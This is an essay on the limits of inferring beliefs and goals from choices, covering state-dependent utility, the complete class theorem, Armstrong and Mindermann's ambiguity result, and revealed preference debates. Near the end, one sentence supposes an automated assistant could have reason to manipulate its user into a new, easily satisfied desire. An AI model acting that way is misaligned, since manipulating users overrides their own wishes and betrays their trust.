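Economists call utility state-dependent when the same prize can be worth different amounts in different states. Drèze (2018), in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, points out that in standard models only the products of probabilities and utility scales affect decisions. Watching more bets doesn't separate the probabilities from the utility scales, because an observer can always multiply the utilities in one state by some number and adjust the probabilities to compensate.

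This limits what we can learn from Savage's theorem, which derives a person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences among bets. According to the theorem, only one set of probabilities fits those preferences. But Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize has the same utility in every state. Savage's axioms require the stallholder to rank prizes the same way in rain and in sun, but they don't require a prize to be worth the same amount in both. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities are the person's actual beliefs, even if the person does have beliefs of the right kind.

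Baccelli gives an example, taken from Schervish and colleagues, in which the probabilities an observer infers from a trader's choices depend on the currency the observer uses. Suppose the trader is equally happy to win a crown if it rains or a crown if it doesn't. An observer who keeps accounts in crowns infers that the trader thinks rain is as likely as not. But suppose a crown buys one florin if it rains and only half a florin if it doesn't. The trader is then equally happy to win one florin if it rains or half a florin if it doesn't, so an observer who keeps accounts in florins infers that the trader thinks dry weather is twice as likely as rain. Each observer assumes that one unit of their own currency is worth the same to the trader whether or not it rains.

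The problem matters in finance, where people use stock option prices to estimate how likely investors think a crash is. If investors value a payout more in a crash because they will be poorer then, the estimate will be too high.

The complete class theorem, one of the results Yudkowsky relies on, derives probabilities from the absence of waste. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, judges a decision procedure by its risk in each possible state of the world, which is its average loss from wrong decisions if that state is true. A Bayes solution is a procedure that minimizes expected risk for some set of probabilities over those states. Wald proves that, under weak conditions, for any other procedure there is a Bayes solution with no more risk in any state.

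The mathematics is the same as for Robert's hospital, with states of the world in place of children and adults, and probabilities in place of prices. Dents like the one that left Robert's third plan without a price aren't a problem here, because risk is an average, so tossing a coin between two procedures gives exactly the mixture of their risks. But the theorem takes the size of the losses in each state as given. If a statistician decides that every loss in rain is twice as bad, the same procedure becomes a Bayes solution for different probabilities, and odds of 2 to 1 on rain become even odds.

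*Complete Class*, an essay defending these theorems as a foundation for probability, also applies one of them to groups whose members share beliefs but want different things. The result is a variant of the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that a group should maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The weights in this version describe how much each person counts, while those in Wald's describe how likely each state is. We can't determine from the proof alone which kind of weight a system is using.

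An observer can sometimes separate beliefs from needs if the person can influence which state comes about. Suppose a student may fail or pass an exam and can change the odds by studying. Let k be the worth of an extra coin to the student after failing, and m its worth after passing. Suppose the observer infers that the products of probability and worth are 2 for failing and 1 for passing if the student doesn't study, and 1 and 1.5 if the student does. The two probabilities must add up to 1 in each case, so

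2/k + 1/m = 1 and 1/k + 1.5/m = 1.

The only solution is k = 4 and m = 2. The student therefore has a 1/2 chance of failing if they don't study and a 1/4 chance if they do, and money is worth twice as much after a failure.

Baccelli proves a general result of this kind. It assumes that the worth of money in a state doesn't depend on which bet the person took, and that changing the odds takes no effort, which few students would accept. The result also doesn't apply to the stallholder, who can't influence the rain.

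Beliefs can be easier to infer from choices when people don't maximize expected utility. Someone might judge each bet by the least favourable of a range of probabilities. This person in effect uses different probabilities for different bets, which can give the observer the extra equations even if the person can't influence the outcome. By Baccelli's analysis, though, bets can't identify the beliefs of someone who can't affect the outcome and satisfies the strictest standard of consistency. Nau recommends asking people how likely they think rain is instead, but that gives up on inferring beliefs from choices.

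### Goals and competence

So far we have assumed that the stallholder is good at getting what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the agent's skills and biases. They assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

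Consider a tennis player who wins nearly every match. Three very different players would hit exactly the same shots.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses shots |
|---|---|
| To win | Picks the best shot for that goal |
| To lose | Picks the worst shot for that goal |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule for every situation |

For any policy, we can define a reward function R, like the one Shah gave his twitching robot, that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. A perfect maximizer of R, a perfect minimizer of −R, and an agent that has no goals and follows a fixed rule then all have the same policy.

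Shah's robot was perfectly competent and had a strange goal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if competence can vary, any goal will fit any policy, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. An observer therefore can't rule out any goal for the tennis player from the matches alone, even one unrelated to tennis.

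Consistency tests can't help, because they examine only the policy, and all these agents share one.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the explanation with no goal or the one with a perfect maximizer of R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The explanation with no goal is hardly longer than the policy, because it consists of the policy and a reward function that is always zero. The perfect maximizer of R adds only an instruction to pick the available action with the highest reward.

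A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour probably needs a longer program, because it has to include the size of each of their biases. In experiments, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can change how much they will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates the person's taste for chocolate from the effect of the number must contain details that can't be determined from the policy alone. Preferring the simplest explanation would therefore tend to favour unrealistic ones.

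Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is not a proof. It also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the realistic explanation is very short. But whatever the right explanation is, its opposite is about equally simple in any reasonable language. Adding two minus signs turns a player who wants to win into one who wants to lose and is terrible at it. Simplicity still doesn't identify the right explanation if we count running time as well as length.

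This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help, since a coach who misreads the tennis player might teach him to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, the observed behaviour fits some goal under which the helper's shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. One popular assumption is that people choose at random but choose better options more often. This rules out the player who wants to lose, since he would have to choose losing shots more often than winning ones. But it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone plans to leave home at eight every morning and always leaves at twenty past, an observer using this assumption will conclude that they like being late.

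Another proposal is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited time and thought, perhaps in the conditions in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also reject its assumption that people's goals roughly match evolutionary fitness.

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. But the agreement has limits. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

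Observers usually know more about an agent than just its policy. If they know that the tennis player has practised every day for ten years and throws his racket when he loses, few will take the tomato theory seriously. But they are relying on assumptions about what practice and anger mean.

### Means and ends

A system's consistent trade-offs don't show whether it wants something for its own sake, even if the observer knows what the system believes and that it is competent. Robert trades money against other things at a steady rate because money saves lives, and a miser might trade at the same rate because he likes owning coins.

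Suppose two households buy firewood. The first burns its logs for warmth, and burning x logs over the winter adds 8√x to its utility. The second collects logs without burning them, and owning x logs also adds 8√x to its utility. Both value money the same way, so each buys logs until the value of another log, 4/√x, equals its price in coins.

| Price of a log | Logs the first household buys | Logs the second household buys |
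|---|---|---|
| 1 coin | 16 | 16 |
| 2 coins | 4 | 4 |
| 4 coins | 1 | 1 |
| 1 coin, after the town provides free heating | 0 | 16 |

Nobody could distinguish the households by changing the price of logs or the size of their budgets. The difference appears only when there is another way to keep warm. (An observer who looked at the chimneys would have noticed sooner.)

The first household's response to free heating shows that it didn't want the logs themselves, but it doesn't show that the household wants warmth for its own sake. It may want to keep an elderly parent healthy, or to stop the pipes from freezing. Testing each possibility requires a different change, such as the parent moving out. An observer can rule out particular ends this way without ever being sure of having found what the household ultimately wants.

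Choices reveal least about a system's goals when they involve the resources that are easiest to use in a consistency test. Wentworth suggested measuring preferences in money or energy because they are useful for almost any purpose. For the same reason, a system's steady implicit price for energy is very weak evidence of its purpose.

### Constraints that look like preferences

A pattern that an observer attributes to preferences sometimes comes from limits on what people can do. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker imagined consumers who choose at random from everything their budgets allow. According to Peck's summary in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (2006), these consumers on average buy less of a good when its price rises, and with two goods their average choices satisfy WARP.

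Suppose each consumer has 12 coins to spend on bread and cheese, and is equally likely to choose any point on the budget line. When a loaf costs 1 coin, a consumer buys anywhere from 0 to 12 loaves, or 6 on average. When it costs 2 coins, the range is 0 to 6 and the average is 3. The average consumer looks like someone who always spends half their money on bread. Yet one consumer might buy 1 loaf at the lower price and 5 at the higher one.

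Becker also considered consumers who try to keep buying the same things whatever happens to prices (Peck 2004). When bread becomes more expensive, people who lived mostly on bread can no longer afford as much of it, so demand falls even though nobody wanted to change what they bought. Becker concluded that falling demand is equally good evidence for treating households as rational or as irrational (quoted on the economics blog Fresh Economic Thinking).

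The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not got rid of rationality. According to *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009), part of Kirzner's argument was that Becker's consumers take prices as given. A model in which people respond to prices at random doesn't explain how the prices arise.

Bronars later used random consumers like Becker's to measure the power of GARP tests. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments in which researchers compared random choice with the hypothesis that people maximize utility. They could do this because they saw individual choices, which are much less orderly than the average. An observer who sees only a market's total purchases can't make that comparison.

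Prices and efficiency can also emerge from random behaviour. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in a market experiment with programs that made random bids and offers. When they then barred the programs from buying for more than the good was worth to them or selling for less than its cost, the market achieved close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade. Ladley's review of such simulations presents them as the next big step after Becker, whose approach had made little progress without computers.

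Suppose one buyer values a lamp at 10 coins and another values it at 4. Each bids a random amount between zero and that value. The seller, whose cost is 2, asks for a random price between 2 and 12. The first buyer's bid will be at least the seller's price 32 percent of the time, and the second buyer's only 5 percent. With these limits on bids, the lamp will usually go to the buyer who values it more, although neither buyer is trying to get it.

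Gode and Sunder conclude that the efficiency of this kind of market comes largely from its structure rather than from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. Critics replied that a trader who never accepts a loss is already rational in an important sense. They also disputed the claim that prices in the simulations settle near the predicted level. The first criticism seems right, because the rule gives each program a value or a cost and forbids any trade that conflicts with it. The experiment therefore shows that a market can achieve nearly all the possible gains from trade even if traders aren't pursuing them, but not that efficient markets can do without values.

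### What was on offer

Whether choices pass a consistency test also depends on how the observer describes the options. Suppose a dinner guest would take an apple if two were left in the bowl, but takes nothing when only one is left because taking the last one would be impolite. If the observer describes the options as "take this apple" and "take nothing", the guest violates WARP by choosing the apple over nothing in one case and nothing over the same apple in the other. The violation disappears if the observer counts taking the last apple and taking one of two as different options.

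The example comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

The dinner party guest cares about manners, but an extra option can also change a choice by giving the chooser information. In an older example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. The customer doesn't want frog's legs, but a restaurant that serves them probably has a good chef, so the steak is a safer choice there.

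An observer can make both records consistent by describing the options in more detail, for example as "the last apple" and "one of two apples". But an observer who can add any detail can make every record consistent, which brings back the triviality objection. To decide which details to add, the observer needs some idea of what the chooser cares about or knows. A fair test of the utility claim therefore already relies on assumptions about goals, which makes it harder to establish the claim first and then ask about goals.

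### Two views of preference

How much this matters depends on what a preference is. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real things that explain what people do, much as electrons explain what physicists observe. They contrast it with behaviourism, which holds that preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing what people do.

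The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that many economists misdescribe their own practice when they say that preferences are just choices. A common argument on his side is that choices also depend on beliefs. Someone who boards a train to Cardiff because they think it is going to Oxford hasn't revealed a preference for Cardiff. To infer anything about where they want to go, an observer must know something about their mind, namely where they think the train is going.

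Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts part of this argument. She grants that economists need to refer to mental states when they describe the options people choose between. In the example, the traveller's option might be "boarding a train that I believe goes to Oxford". But once an economist has described the options properly, a preference can still be a pattern in the traveller's choices among them. She thinks economists can concede this much and keep the usual methods of revealed preference theory.

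Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, is surprised that revealed preference theory has lasted so long under such strong criticism, and notes that several philosophers besides Thoma have recently offered new arguments for it.

A behaviourist can accept much of what the stallholder's bets leave open, because if two combinations of beliefs and needs predict the same choices, there may be nothing further for an economist to find out. A mentalist thinks that at most one combination is right and that the observer doesn't yet know which. The claim that a system has a goal makes most sense on the mentalist view, because it means more than that a utility function fits the system's choices. A behaviourist could still use the word "goal", but only for a pattern of behaviour, perhaps one that covers a very wide range of circumstances.

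### Evidence beyond the original choices

The two explanations of the stallholder's price predict different responses to new information. Suppose she hears a forecast, which she trusts completely, that gives rain a probability of one half. If she had thought rain twice as likely as sun and valued money equally in both, her price for a rainy-day coin will fall from 2 to 1. If she had already expected even odds, it will stay at 2. This experiment works because the observer knows what she believes after the forecast, which cannot be inferred from her bets alone.

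Experiments of this kind don't automatically solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a policy already includes what the agent would do in every new situation. Suppose the tennis player takes lessons and wins even more often. He may want to win and have become better at it, or want to lose and have become worse at it. The observer can choose between these explanations only by making an assumption about how the player works, such as "good lessons help people get what they want", which most people would find easy to accept.

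An intervention can also change the goal that an observer is trying to find. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulative advertising. Someone who starts buying a product after seeing such an advertisement may have acquired a new desire, or the advertisement may have led them to act against their existing ones. Both explanations fit the purchases. An automated assistant that gave even a small probability to the first explanation might have a reason to manipulate its user, if the new desire was very easy to satisfy and satisfying it did little damage to the old ones.

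Inspecting the mechanism can help when neither choices nor new circumstances are available. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds a full house of kings and tens. Her opponent can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She decides to call, matching his bet so that they compare hands.

A woman playing cards against a man may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. These goals are exact opposites in this game, but they lead to the same action because she estimates her chances differently in each case.

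If the player were a computer program, an observer could read its code. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the code settles the question only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. Researchers would have to find out what each part responds to, for example by changing the cards while keeping the opponent's behaviour the same and recording which signals change.

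They might find a signal that rises with the strength of her cards, and find that raising it artificially makes her call. That would be good evidence that she was playing for the money, though not that she wanted the money for its own sake.
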